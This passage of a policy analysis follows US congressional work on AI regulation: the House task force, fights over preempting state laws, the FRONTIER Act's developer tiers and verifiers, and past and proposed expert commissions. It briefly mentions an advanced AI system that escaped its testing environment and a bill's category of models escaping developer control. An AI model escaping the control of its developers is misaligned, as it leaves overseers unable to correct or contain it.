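Congress can override, or preempt, state law by setting either a floor, which is a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed. The task force explained the difference and noted that preemption had benefits and drawbacks. A single national rule saves companies from following 50 different ones, while state laws can protect people sooner and let legislators see what works. The task force recommended only studying existing rules.

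The task force had treated federal preemption of state AI laws as a question for careful research. Five months later, in May 2025, House Republicans passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Obernolte supported the ban. Preemption had become a partisan dispute in the House, but senators of both parties rejected this broadest version on 1 July, voting 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

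The task force was also cautious about catastrophic risk, and its report has no chapter on the subject. The closest passages are in the chapter on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The members found little evidence at the time for restricting these models, and advised Congress to focus on demonstrable harms and physical threats. They did not propose requiring developers of the most capable systems to test them, publish safety plans or report accidents.

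That was a defensible reading of the evidence in 2024, and probably the most the members could agree on. But it left the report with no starting point for writing a law on advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan had to look elsewhere, mainly to the states, which had begun to regulate developers of advanced AI.

### A bill from the co-chairs and a commission for one party

In November 2025 Lieu told the news site TechCrunch that he was preparing a package of more than 200 pages. He planned to include penalties for fraud committed with AI, protection for whistleblowers, computing resources for universities, and testing and disclosure by companies that make large language models. He said he was trying to write a bill that a Republican House, Senate and White House could accept, rather than the one he would write if the decision were his alone.

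Lieu and Obernolte, the two people best placed to build on the task force's report, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act on 27 April 2026. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *American Leadership in AI Act of 2026* (2026), lists only four cosponsors, one Republican and three Democrats, and no action after the bill's introduction. Five weeks after the bill's introduction, Obernolte published a different text with Trahan.

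By then Lieu was also co-chairing the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which Jeffries had set up on 9 December 2025. His fellow co-chairs were Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Foushee had also served on the 2024 task force. Frank Pallone and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrats on the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, joined as additional co-chairs because of those positions.

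Despite its name, this is closer to a one-party task force than a congressional commission, because it has no outside commissioners and reports to a party leader.

Democrats had practical reasons for working alone. They could not revive the bipartisan task force without Johnson. Republican leaders had just tried to use the annual defence bill to preempt state AI laws, and two days after Jeffries announced the commission, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. Democrats were also preparing for a possible House majority, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described the panel as looking at AI policies to take up if they won one. Such a group can settle differences among Democrats, but it gives Republicans no part in the result.

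### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), the draft was 269 pages long, and the two wanted comments from industry, researchers and the public before introducing a bill. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, noted that when the draft came out, Illinois legislators had just passed a safety bill for advanced models and the White House had issued an executive order on AI security.

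Much of the draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), covers subjects the task force addressed. Its four parts deal with advanced models, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. It includes AI teaching in schools, scholarships, centres at community colleges, better statistics on jobs and the national research computing resource that the CREATE AI Act would also establish. Kelley (2026) pointed out in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would write existing programmes into law. One of these is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it. The cybersecurity part would extend a 2015 law on sharing information about threats until fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's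 *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

The two sponsors relied heavily on further study in the part on worker protection. One of its seven sections concerns what employers disclose under the law that requires advance notice of mass layoffs. The other six provide for employment forecasts, a forecasting competition, updated lists of occupations, a study of help for displaced workers and two reports. Obernolte also leads the Economy of the Future Commission Act, which would create another body to study AI.

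The rules for developers were new. The draft applied to companies with more than $50 million in revenue that had trained a model using over 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), with a higher tier at $500 million. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, by one of three routes:

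- the model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Companies would have had to publish how they managed such risks and submit to outside verification. Staff who reported problems would have been protected from retaliation. In exchange, the draft would have preempted some state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that for three years states could not have made or enforced laws "targeting the development of AI models".

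This was much narrower than the ten-year ban that the House had passed in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance so far for significant federal action, but added that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. It also reported a complaint from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, that the draft would turn a minimum standard in the states into the national maximum. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

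On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They predicted that the technology industry would use the clause in court to strike down state laws. One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican. In February the White House had told Utah's Senate leader that Fiefia's AI safety bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate.

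### Lieu's objection and Scalise's

The Democratic commission rejected the draft on the day it came out. Its leaders said it did "not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not be the basis for productive talks. They had spent months meeting civil society groups, companies, unions and academics, and said many of these organisations agreed with them. The AFL-CIO, the ACLU and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety advocacy group, all opposed the preemption clause.

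A few days later, Lieu said the commission spoke only for itself, not for the party's leaders or all House Democrats. He agreed with Trahan that the matter was urgent but thought she didn't have enough support. "In Congress, you have to build a consensus," he told reporters, according to Roll Call. He promised that the commission would have its own framework ready for Jeffries by the end of the year, for Democrats to use if they controlled the House in 2027.

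He was right that a bill without broad support would fail. But Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft so that people could object before the text was final. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, later defended them for this reason, saying that he had backed the first draft in order to develop a better bill and that he thought the process had worked. The changes that followed support his view, though the commission's refusal may have helped bring them about. Democrats also had a political reason to wait, because they could expect a stronger position after the midterm elections.

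Opposition from the Republican leadership was potentially more damaging, since Republicans controlled the floor. Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana wanted AI legislation to come from the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, rather than from Obernolte. Scalise supported preemption but did not say how long it should last or which state laws it should cover.

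Obernolte and Trahan both sit on that committee, so the disagreement was over who would lead. Chairing the task force had made Obernolte the best-known House Republican on AI, but it gave him no control over the House's agenda. Guthrie could decide whether to hold a markup on AI, and Scalise could decide whether a bill reached the floor.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Its cosponsors were Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and Democrats Suhas Subramanyan of Virginia and Peters. Franklin had been on the 2024 task force.

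The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the bill covers one part of the June draft. Trahan's office described it as an update of the commerce portions. The narrower scope probably made the bill easier to handle. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows that the Speaker referred it to Energy and Commerce and to the Science Committee, whereas the draft's education, labour and fraud provisions could have brought in several more committees. But the sponsors left out most of what the draft had taken from the task force's report.

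The bill sorts developers into tiers by the size of their models and their finances. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who falls into it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on the abilities, uses and risks of each new model; report critical safety incidents |
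| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass an independent audit every year; register with the government; report catastrophic risks, including from models used only inside the company |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether the safety measures are adequate |

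Measuring spending as well as revenue improves on the June draft because it identifies companies that invest heavily in AI. But a company that spent billions on a powerful model and sold almost nothing would still be in the lowest tier, because it would not have $50 million in revenue. It would have some duties there, whereas the June draft would have exempted it completely.

An auditor checks whether the company has followed the rules and its own framework. A verifier, who can see unredacted records at any time, judges whether the framework and the company's other safety measures work well enough. The standard requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk but sets no fixed limit on that risk, so a verifier who expected enormous benefits could accept a substantial risk.

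Developers would also choose and pay their verifiers. Banks had a similar arrangement with the credit rating agencies that overrated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The sponsors tried to limit this conflict of interest by having the Commerce Department license the verifiers and the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether they remain independent. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

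The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for breaking the reporting rules. The bill would make this the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which would protect companies from improvised orders but also rule out other emergency measures.

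None of this came from the task force. Its members asked in 2024 for threats to be evaluated, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let an official stop a company from using its own model. Events help to explain the change. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Houchin cited an advanced system's escape from its testing environment that week, evidently the OpenAI case. The bill counts loss of control as a critical safety incident, so the developer would probably have had to report the escape.

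### A narrower override of state law

In the July bill, the sponsors also rewrote the preemption clause, replacing a three-year freeze on state laws about model development with a ban on new state duties for developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, apply their general laws and set rules for their own purchases.

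The new clause affects fewer laws, but Trahan's summary gives no date on which it would lapse. The summary lists the clause's targets as three state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Those states could therefore lose their rules before the Commerce Department writes the federal ones, which the bill gives it 180 days to do. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing methods for AI, asked the sponsors to leave state laws in place until their replacements were ready.

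AVERI nevertheless called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far. Its comments appear in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that leaves out the bill's opponents. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called it the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, but thought that passing it looked like "a pretty heavy lift". Public Knowledge, which had criticised the draft, also came to support the bill, according to a Trahan statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

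ARI was less satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it again objected to preemption and added that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had protected them from retaliation. Keeping the bill within two committees may have required dropping that section, since employment law usually belongs to a third.

The bill was still pending before Energy and Commerce in September, despite appeals that month for a House vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor either.

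### After the election

On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. She said the text would follow, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. In the main change, state laws that protect people more than the federal law does would remain in force, Broadband Breakfast reported. The federal rules would become a floor, one of two options the task force described in 2024 without choosing between them.

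The revision addresses much of what Democrats, unions and state lawmakers disliked about the June draft, but it also removes what many of the bill's other supporters wanted. Obernolte had promised developers clear rules and a uniform national standard, and Trahan had praised the July bill for offering a single standard. If California could still add its own requirements, companies would again have to follow several sets of rules. Trahan made the November announcement alone, and any new version will still need Republican votes.

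Trahan will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress if it does not pass in the next four weeks. Scalise's preference for Guthrie will matter much less then, because Democrats will choose the committee chairs and control the House floor. Pallone and Lofgren are in line to lead the two committees that received the FRONTIER Act, and both co-chair the Democratic commission that turned down its predecessor. The commission had little power in June, but its members could decide in January whether the bill gets a markup.

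The commission does not appear to have published its own framework by early December, though Lieu's deadline is the end of the month. His co-chairs and Trahan will need to agree on one text if House Democrats want to pass a bill in their first months in the majority. Lieu has worked with Obernolte on one AI report and one AI bill, which may help when Democrats need Republicans again.

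## Which expert commissions on AI have been proposed but not created?

Since the National Security Commission on AI closed in 2021, members of Congress have introduced two main bills to create another expert commission on AI, and neither has got out of committee. The National AI Commission Act of 2023 would have created a 20-member commission to design a system for regulating AI. The Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026 would create a smaller one to recommend how Congress should respond to the effects of AI on jobs, education and taxes. Congress would not have to act on either commission's report. Other members have tried to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, a permanent office that advised Congress from the 1970s until 1995.

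### A commission to design AI regulation

Ted Lieu, who later co-chaired the House AI task force, introduced the National AI Commission Act on 20 June 2023 with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo. Brian Schatz planned a Senate version, according to *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2023). Lieu wanted Congress to regulate AI but thought its members did not yet know enough to do it well. If Congress tried to regulate AI at once, he told an audience at Georgetown's law school, "I'm not sure we could even define it," according to the law firm analysis *The National AI Commission Act* (Mintz, 2023).

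The *National AI Commission Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023) would have created a commission of 20 members, split equally between the parties. The Republican and Democratic leaders in each chamber would have appointed three members each. The President would have appointed the other eight, but would have had to choose four of them from lists supplied by the opposing party's leaders in Congress.

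The bill required every commissioner to have a background in computer science, civil society, industry and the workforce, or government, and barred any one of these groups from holding a majority. It did not exclude people with a financial interest in AI.

The commission would have reviewed how federal agencies oversaw AI and whether they had the capacity to do so. It would have recommended any new government structures and assessed whether a body to oversee powerful general-purpose systems was feasible. It would also have sorted uses of AI by risk, from unacceptable to minimal, as the European Union was doing in its AI Act. Lieu told the Georgetown audience that the United States could wait to see which parts of the European law worked and copy those.

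The commission had to report three times:

- an interim report within six months of the last appointment, with proposals for any urgent rules or enforcement;
- a final report within another six months, recommending "a comprehensive, binding regulatory framework";
- a follow-up report within a further year, to revise the advice in the light of new developments.

That wording let the commissioners decide what kind of regulation to propose, but not whether any was needed. It gave the commission a clearer job than most study bodies get, but also gave opponents of regulation a reason to vote against what was only a study.

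Federal agencies would have had to answer the commission's requests, but it could not have compelled a company to hand over documents. If someone refused a request, it could only have notified congressional committees and investigators with the authority to compel compliance. The bill provided no sum of money.

Lieu also presented the commission as more transparent than private meetings between members of Congress and AI experts, but the bill did little to guarantee this. It did not require public meetings or publication of the commission's reports. It placed the commission in the legislative branch, which the Freedom of Information Act does not cover, and the sponsors did not say whether FACA would apply. EPIC's lawsuit against NSCAI had shown three years earlier how much a commission's transparency depended on such details.

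### Why the 2023 bill stalled

Chuck Schumer announced his own plan for expert forums the day after Lieu introduced his bill, and Mintz noted that House leaders had given no sign of supporting the bill. Asked about Schumer's plan at Georgetown, Lieu replied that Schumer had not introduced any legislation and that his forums sounded "like a commission to me". The forums and the proposed commission were similar enough for Democratic leaders to see little need for both.

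The bill had five cosponsors from each party, according to AIP's *National AI Commission Act* tracking page. They ranged from Pramila Jayapal, who led the House's progressive Democrats, to Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican on the Armed Services Committee. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies, both endorsed the bill. They could both do so because it left the content of the regulation to the commissioners.

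None of this support led to a hearing or a vote. LegiScan's *US HB4223* lists no action after the House referred the bill to the Science Committee on the day Lieu introduced it. In February 2024, when House leaders created the task force, Lieu's office was still promoting the commission in a summary of his work, *Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2024). But House leaders now had their own study group, and they had chosen its members without passing a law or letting the President appoint eight of them. Buck resigned from the House in March, and the bill expired the following January.

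The bill might not have led to regulation even if Congress had passed it quickly. If it had become law by August 2023 and everyone had met the deadlines, the final report would have been due in September 2024. A new Congress under Republican control would then have decided what to do with it.

### A commission on jobs, training and taxes

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Mike Rounds, one of the four hosts of the Senate forums, introduced the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 11 March. Jay Obernolte and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, announced a House version on 21 April in *Rep. Obernolte, Rep. Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The commission would recommend laws on the economic changes AI brings, but its subjects do not include the risks of advanced AI.

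The commission would have ten voting members. The Speaker and the Senate majority leader would choose three each, and the two minority leaders would choose two each. Each leader would have to pick one sitting member of their own chamber. The other six commissioners would be outsiders with a national reputation in AI, education, workforce retraining or taxation. The deputy secretaries of Education, Labor, Commerce and the Treasury would take part without a vote.

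This arrangement gives the majority party six of the ten votes whenever one party controls both chambers. Republicans would have had the advantage in 2026, and Democrats would have it from January. The sponsors want "consensus legislative recommendations", but a simple majority of the members present and voting could adopt them. If the majority party's six members voted together, the report would lose most of its value as a bipartisan document. The co-chairs, a Democrat and a Republican from different chambers, could make that less likely.

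Leaders could not appoint anyone with a personal or financial interest in the commission's work. Read literally, the rule would exclude company executives like those who sat on NSCAI. The commission could accept donated services and property, but not money, so AI companies could still help with its research.

The most important difference from the 2023 bill is that this commission could subpoena documents and testimony, a power few commissions have. The co-chairs would sign each subpoena, so the two parties would probably have to agree on it. A witness who refused to comply could face the same criminal charge as someone who defies a congressional committee. Companies know far more than the government about which tasks they have given to AI and whether they have cut hiring as a result, so the commission might learn things that federal surveys miss.

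The bill would also appropriate $5.25 million directly, so the commission would not have to wait for a later spending law. That is about half of what NSCAI could draw on, and the commission's assignment is broad. Besides schools, training and unemployment support, the bill lists ten other subjects for recommendations, including data centres' demand for energy, the safety of autonomous vehicles, supply chains for robotics, and the value to small businesses of AI models that anyone can download and adapt.

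The commission would have to meet within 60 days of the bill becoming law and publish an interim report within seven months. By then it would have to estimate how AI will change employment over five and ten years in each of the about 1,000 industries in the most detailed federal classification. It would also have to state its confidence in these estimates and comment on how AI might affect federal revenue. Hiring staff could take up much of the seven months, so the first forecasts would probably be crude. The final report would be due 13 months after enactment.

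The bill would exempt the commission from both FACA and the Freedom of Information Act, but the interim report would have to be public. The final report would go to twelve congressional committees and four cabinet secretaries, and the commission could spend its last 120 days testifying about the report and distributing it.

Warner argues that the bill is needed because AI will change nearly every part of the economy whether or not the country is ready. *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) lists endorsements from Google, Meta, Microsoft and IBM, and from two groups that campaign on AI safety. It also lists an association of human resources managers but no labour union, a notable gap for a commission about workers, and the bill doesn't reserve a seat for unions.

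The U.S. Senate referred Warner's bill to its Commerce Committee. The House text, *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), went to five committees, which shows that even a bill to study AI can fall under the separate jurisdictions that a commission is supposed to cut across. In the summer, PolicySoup's *H.R. 8345 (119th) Political Perspectives* still listed the House bill as in committee. Both bills will expire on 3 January unless Congress passes one of them.

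### What either commission could do if Congress ignored it

| | National AI Commission Act (2023) | Economy of the Future Commission Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How should the government regulate AI? | How should Congress respond to the economic effects of AI? |
| Members | 20 | 10 voting, 4 non-voting |
| Who appoints them | Party leaders in Congress choose 12 and the President 8 | Party leaders in Congress choose all voting members |
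| Balance between parties | Equal | 6 to 4 if one party controls both chambers |
| Sitting members of Congress | None required | 4 |
| Subpoenas | No | Yes |
| Money | No sum given | $5.25 million |
| Final report | Six months after the interim report | 13 months after enactment |
| Duty to respond to it | None | Four cabinet secretaries must each assess it within 60 days |
| If Congress does nothing | The commission reports once more a year later, then closes | Commissioners can testify for up to 120 days, then the commission closes |

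The 2026 bill would require weaker assessments from the secretaries than the point-by-point response Congress required from the Pentagon after NSCAI's final report. A secretary could comply with a few pages of general comment. Most of the commission's advice would in any case concern laws, which a department cannot pass.

The four sitting members of Congress may be more useful, since they could introduce the commission's recommendations as bills and argue for them in their own committees. Under the 2023 bill, the commissioners would have needed someone in Congress to do that. Neither bill includes a fast track that would bring the recommendations to a vote.

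### Baird's proposal for a commission on AI risk

In October 2026 Zoë Baird, a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress and a former adviser to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed a commission on AI risk, which the Warner bill leaves out. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird 2026) argues that the leaders of the main AI companies are asking for regulation, so Congress should stop debating whether to act and decide what the government's role should be.

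Baird would include the leaders of congressional committees on technology, commerce and national security, along with former officials, independent experts and people from public interest groups and companies. Developers would have seats but would not be the only voice of the private sector. The commission would answer four questions:

- What should the federal government do, what can it already do, and what must it urgently learn to do?
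- What are the duties of companies that develop AI and those that deploy it, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should developers, agencies and allied governments share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

She would give the commission six months for its first report, and cites the commissions that followed the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that the method works. She argues that Congress should immediately require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies while the commission works out the other safeguards. This partly answers the objection that a commission delays legislation.

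It also creates a difficulty, because the immediate measures need a law or an executive order and are among the most disputed parts of AI policy. If Congress could agree on compulsory safety reviews, it would already have settled many of the questions the commission is meant to answer. The commission would then be most useful on the rest, such as which agency should be in charge and how to share information with allies.

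Baird hoped the work would begin soon enough for the new Congress to be ready to legislate by spring. That now looks unlikely, because Congress has not yet created the commission and NSCAI took about seven months from the signing of its law to its first full meeting. She does not say how many members the commission would have, what it would cost, whether it could issue subpoenas or what Congress would have to do with its report.

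Some other proposals use the word "commission" for bodies with different jobs. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) proposes a permanent regulator, perhaps with five members, which might have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation. The *Artificial Intelligence for Advancing Literacy and Learning Act* (BillSponsor) would create a commission on teaching people about AI, but its members would represent federal agencies and the head of the White House science office would chair it.

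### Private commissions on AI and work

On 11 June 2026, while the Warner bill was pending, two think tanks, the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the left-leaning Urban Institute, launched a private commission on much of the same subject. Raimondo co-chairs it with Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House. In September the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce (2026) named 20 commissioners, including the heads of the Business Roundtable, the Communications Workers of America and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. It plans to hear from workers, visit employers and issue policy "playbooks" before a final report in 2027.

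The sponsors of this commission did not need an act of Congress, and they could give a union leader a seat, which the Warner bill does not guarantee. But the commission cannot compel companies to provide information, and it depends on donors. Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* page invites support from companies, charities and individuals. It also says the work could inform presidential platforms, so Congress is not the only intended audience. In November, Raimondo said she had "almost no confidence" that the federal government would address the threat to jobs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026).

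The bill's sponsors, Warner and Rounds, co-chaired the second group, a task force on AI. SCSP, the private successor to NSCAI, announced it on 10 March, the day before they introduced the bill, and said they would work with Ylli Bajraktari and a co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia. SCSP published the task force's final report, *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, in December, with 19 recommendations. The task force found that AI had not caused mass unemployment, that hiring for entry-level jobs had stalled in some fields for disputed reasons, and that the government lacked timely data.

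One of its ideas suits this uncertainty well: Congress would set measurable thresholds in advance, and workers would get extra help if the labour market crossed them. Legislators who disagree about how many jobs AI will eliminate could still agree on what to do if it eliminates a great many. Other recommendations, such as subsidised AI accounts for students and small businesses, are closer to the interests of the task force's corporate partner. The two senators now have a detailed report on most of their proposed commission's main subjects, which may make the commission harder to justify, although a public body could add evidence obtained by subpoena.

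Baird's experience offers some support for private panels. The Markle Foundation, which she then led, convened a task force on national security information in 2002, and she writes that the task force gave the official commission on the 11 September attacks a head start.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

A temporary commission spends its first months finding people and closes soon after they have learned the subject. Congress once had a permanent alternative, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created by law in 1972, when many members felt they depended too heavily on the executive branch for advice on new technology. OTA began work in 1974.

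A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed OTA. Committee chairs usually requested the studies, so a committee with power over the subject was normally waiting for the results. OTA's staff assembled a panel of outside experts and interested groups to advise on each study, and sent drafts to reviewers. The report set out several policy options and their likely consequences without choosing between them, which helped OTA serve both parties but left the hardest judgements to Congress.

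OTA published about 750 reports and other papers in 23 years. Some dealt with questions that AI has raised again. A 1984 report examined how computerised automation in factories would affect jobs, training and working conditions, and a 1987 report examined employers' use of computers to monitor their staff.

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to cut the cost of Congress itself. OTA, which spent about $22 million a year and had around 200 staff, was an easy target. Critics said its studies duplicated the work of other bodies and often arrived too late, since a full assessment could take two years. Some conservatives also thought it was biased, a complaint dating from its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence plans in the 1980s. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, tried and failed to save a smaller version of the office. It closed in September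 1995.

The delays were a weakness, and they would matter more for AI than for most of OTA's subjects. But $22 million was only about 1% of what Congress spent on the legislative branch, so cost alone does not explain the closure. Closing the office let the new majority show that it was cutting Congress's own budget, and few voters had heard of OTA.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but did not repeal the 1972 law that created it. Congress could therefore revive the office just by funding it in the annual spending bill for the legislative branch, although most advocates would also like to change how it works. Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, tried repeatedly to revive it before he left the House in 2015. In 2018 the House rejected a proposal by Mark Takano, a California Democrat, to provide $2.5 million. The next year the House Appropriations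 Committee approved $6 million, but the final spending law left it out.

Takano and Bill Foster introduced a bill in 2019 to restart the office under a new name and make it faster and more responsive to individual members. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, and Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate, but it did not pass. The House's committee on modernising Congress also recommended bringing back an improved OTA.

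### The unit inside the Government Accountability Office

One reason was that Congress could already get technology assessments from its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which had begun a small programme of them in 2002. In January 2019 GAO created a larger unit called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, which has since grown to more than 100 staff. Later that year the National Academy of Public Administration, which had studied the question at Congress's request, advised strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead of reopening OTA.

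In 2018, GAO used the unit to assess AI's uses in cybersecurity, vehicles, criminal justice and finance. It published a framework in 2021 for checking whether agencies use AI responsibly, and a report in 2025 on the effects of generative AI on people and the environment. Its newer assessments also set out policy options, much as OTA's did, and it produces two-page briefings for members who need an answer quickly.

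The GAO unit benefits from being part of an existing institution with several thousand employees and a reputation for independence. Supporters of OTA reply that auditors mostly look back at whether a programme worked, whereas Congress needs advice on technologies that have no programme yet. Unlike GAO, OTA also had a board of members from both parties who chose its work and had reasons to defend it. GAO has no general right to demand records from private companies, so its staff must rely largely on public information and voluntary interviews to study the most advanced AI systems.

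Congress can cut or close either kind of office even though both are permanent. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by nearly half. Congress did not adopt the cut, but it could have done so with just an ordinary spending bill, which is how it closed OTA thirty years earlier.

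## When has a commission's advice become law in other fields?

Congress passed two major laws on the advice of the 9/11 Commission, and it let a series of commissions close more than 350 military bases. Supporters of an AI commission usually cite the 9/11 Commission, as Zoë Baird did in October 2026, but critics can point to commissions with equally eminent members whose reports Congress ignored. Most of the successful commissions followed a crisis, had a bill ready to include their proposals, or worked under a rule that made their advice policy unless Congress objected.

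### The 9/11 Commission

Congress created the commission in late 2002 with ten members, no more than five from one party, and barred anyone serving in government, including members of Congress, from joining it. The commissioners could issue subpoenas but needed only three. According to Just Security, an online law journal that compared six commissions, the chair and vice chair later said that the threat of a subpoena was itself a powerful incentive.

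All ten members of the 9/11 Commission endorsed its final report in July 2004. The report made 41 recommendations, and that December Congress enacted some of the largest, creating a Director of National Intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center. Congress seldom reorganises the government in five months, but the attacks were still recent, the victims' families lobbied hard, and 2004 was an election year.

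The 9/11 Commission closed in August 2004, so its members raised private money for a successor, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, to press for its remaining recommendations. In December 2005 they graded the government on each recommendation. The grades included one A-minus, 12 Bs, 12 Ds and five Fs. Democrats campaigned in 2006 on enacting what remained, won both chambers, and passed a second law in August 2007.

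In Just Security's assessment, Congress largely enacted the recommendations. There is no agreed figure for the share enacted, partly because some recommendations were broad goals, such as defending American ideals abroad, that no law could fully achieve.

### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Congress created this commission alongside NSCAI in 2018 and asked it for a strategy against cyberattacks. Its co-chairs were Senator Angus King, a Maine independent, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican. Jim Langevin, who had helped create NSCAI, was also a commissioner. All three sat on the committees that write the annual defence law.

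The Cyberspace Solarium Commission published 82 recommendations in March 2020, many of them already in legislative form (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 116-458*). That December, it counted 26 of them in the defence law for fiscal 2021, which also included 19 of NSCAI's (Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 2020). The most important of these 26 created a National Cyber Director in the White House. No single attack forced Congress to act, and the news that Russian hackers had entered federal agencies through the software company SolarWinds came days after both chambers had approved the bill.

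The same law required the commission to report every year on the status of its recommendations. A private successor, CSC 2.0, continued the reports after the commission closed. *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) gives percentages for the original 82 recommendations, and the table converts these percentages into counts.

| Status | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
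| Implemented | 18 | 25 | 33 | 39 | 29 |
| Nearing implementation, or partly implemented | 11 | 23 | 23 | 26 | 28 |
| On track | 36 | 22 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Limited progress or serious obstacles | 17 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 11 |

CyberScoop noted that the fifth report, in October 2025, was the first to find that the country had gone backwards. The Trump administration had closed a centre that combined intelligence on cyber threats, abolished a council through which companies shared information with the government, and broken up expertise in the State Department's cyber bureau. It had also proposed cutting about a third of the staff at the main civilian cyber defence agency. The National Cyber Director's office survived, and the Senate confirmed a new director in August 2025.

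The people who made these counts work to promote the recommendations, and they treat an executive order or other "definitive action" as equal to a law. Their descriptions can also make the results look better than they are. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Solarium Chairs Announce Progress Report of Commission Agenda for 2021* (2021) described over 75% of the recommendations as on track when 22% were in place. Ma writes that more than three-quarters of all 116 recommendations, including those from later papers, are implemented or nearly so, but the figures in Ma's chart add up to 68%. Even so, CSC 2.0 has published a result for every recommendation, including the failures, whereas NSCAI left no comparable record.

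### The biotechnology commission

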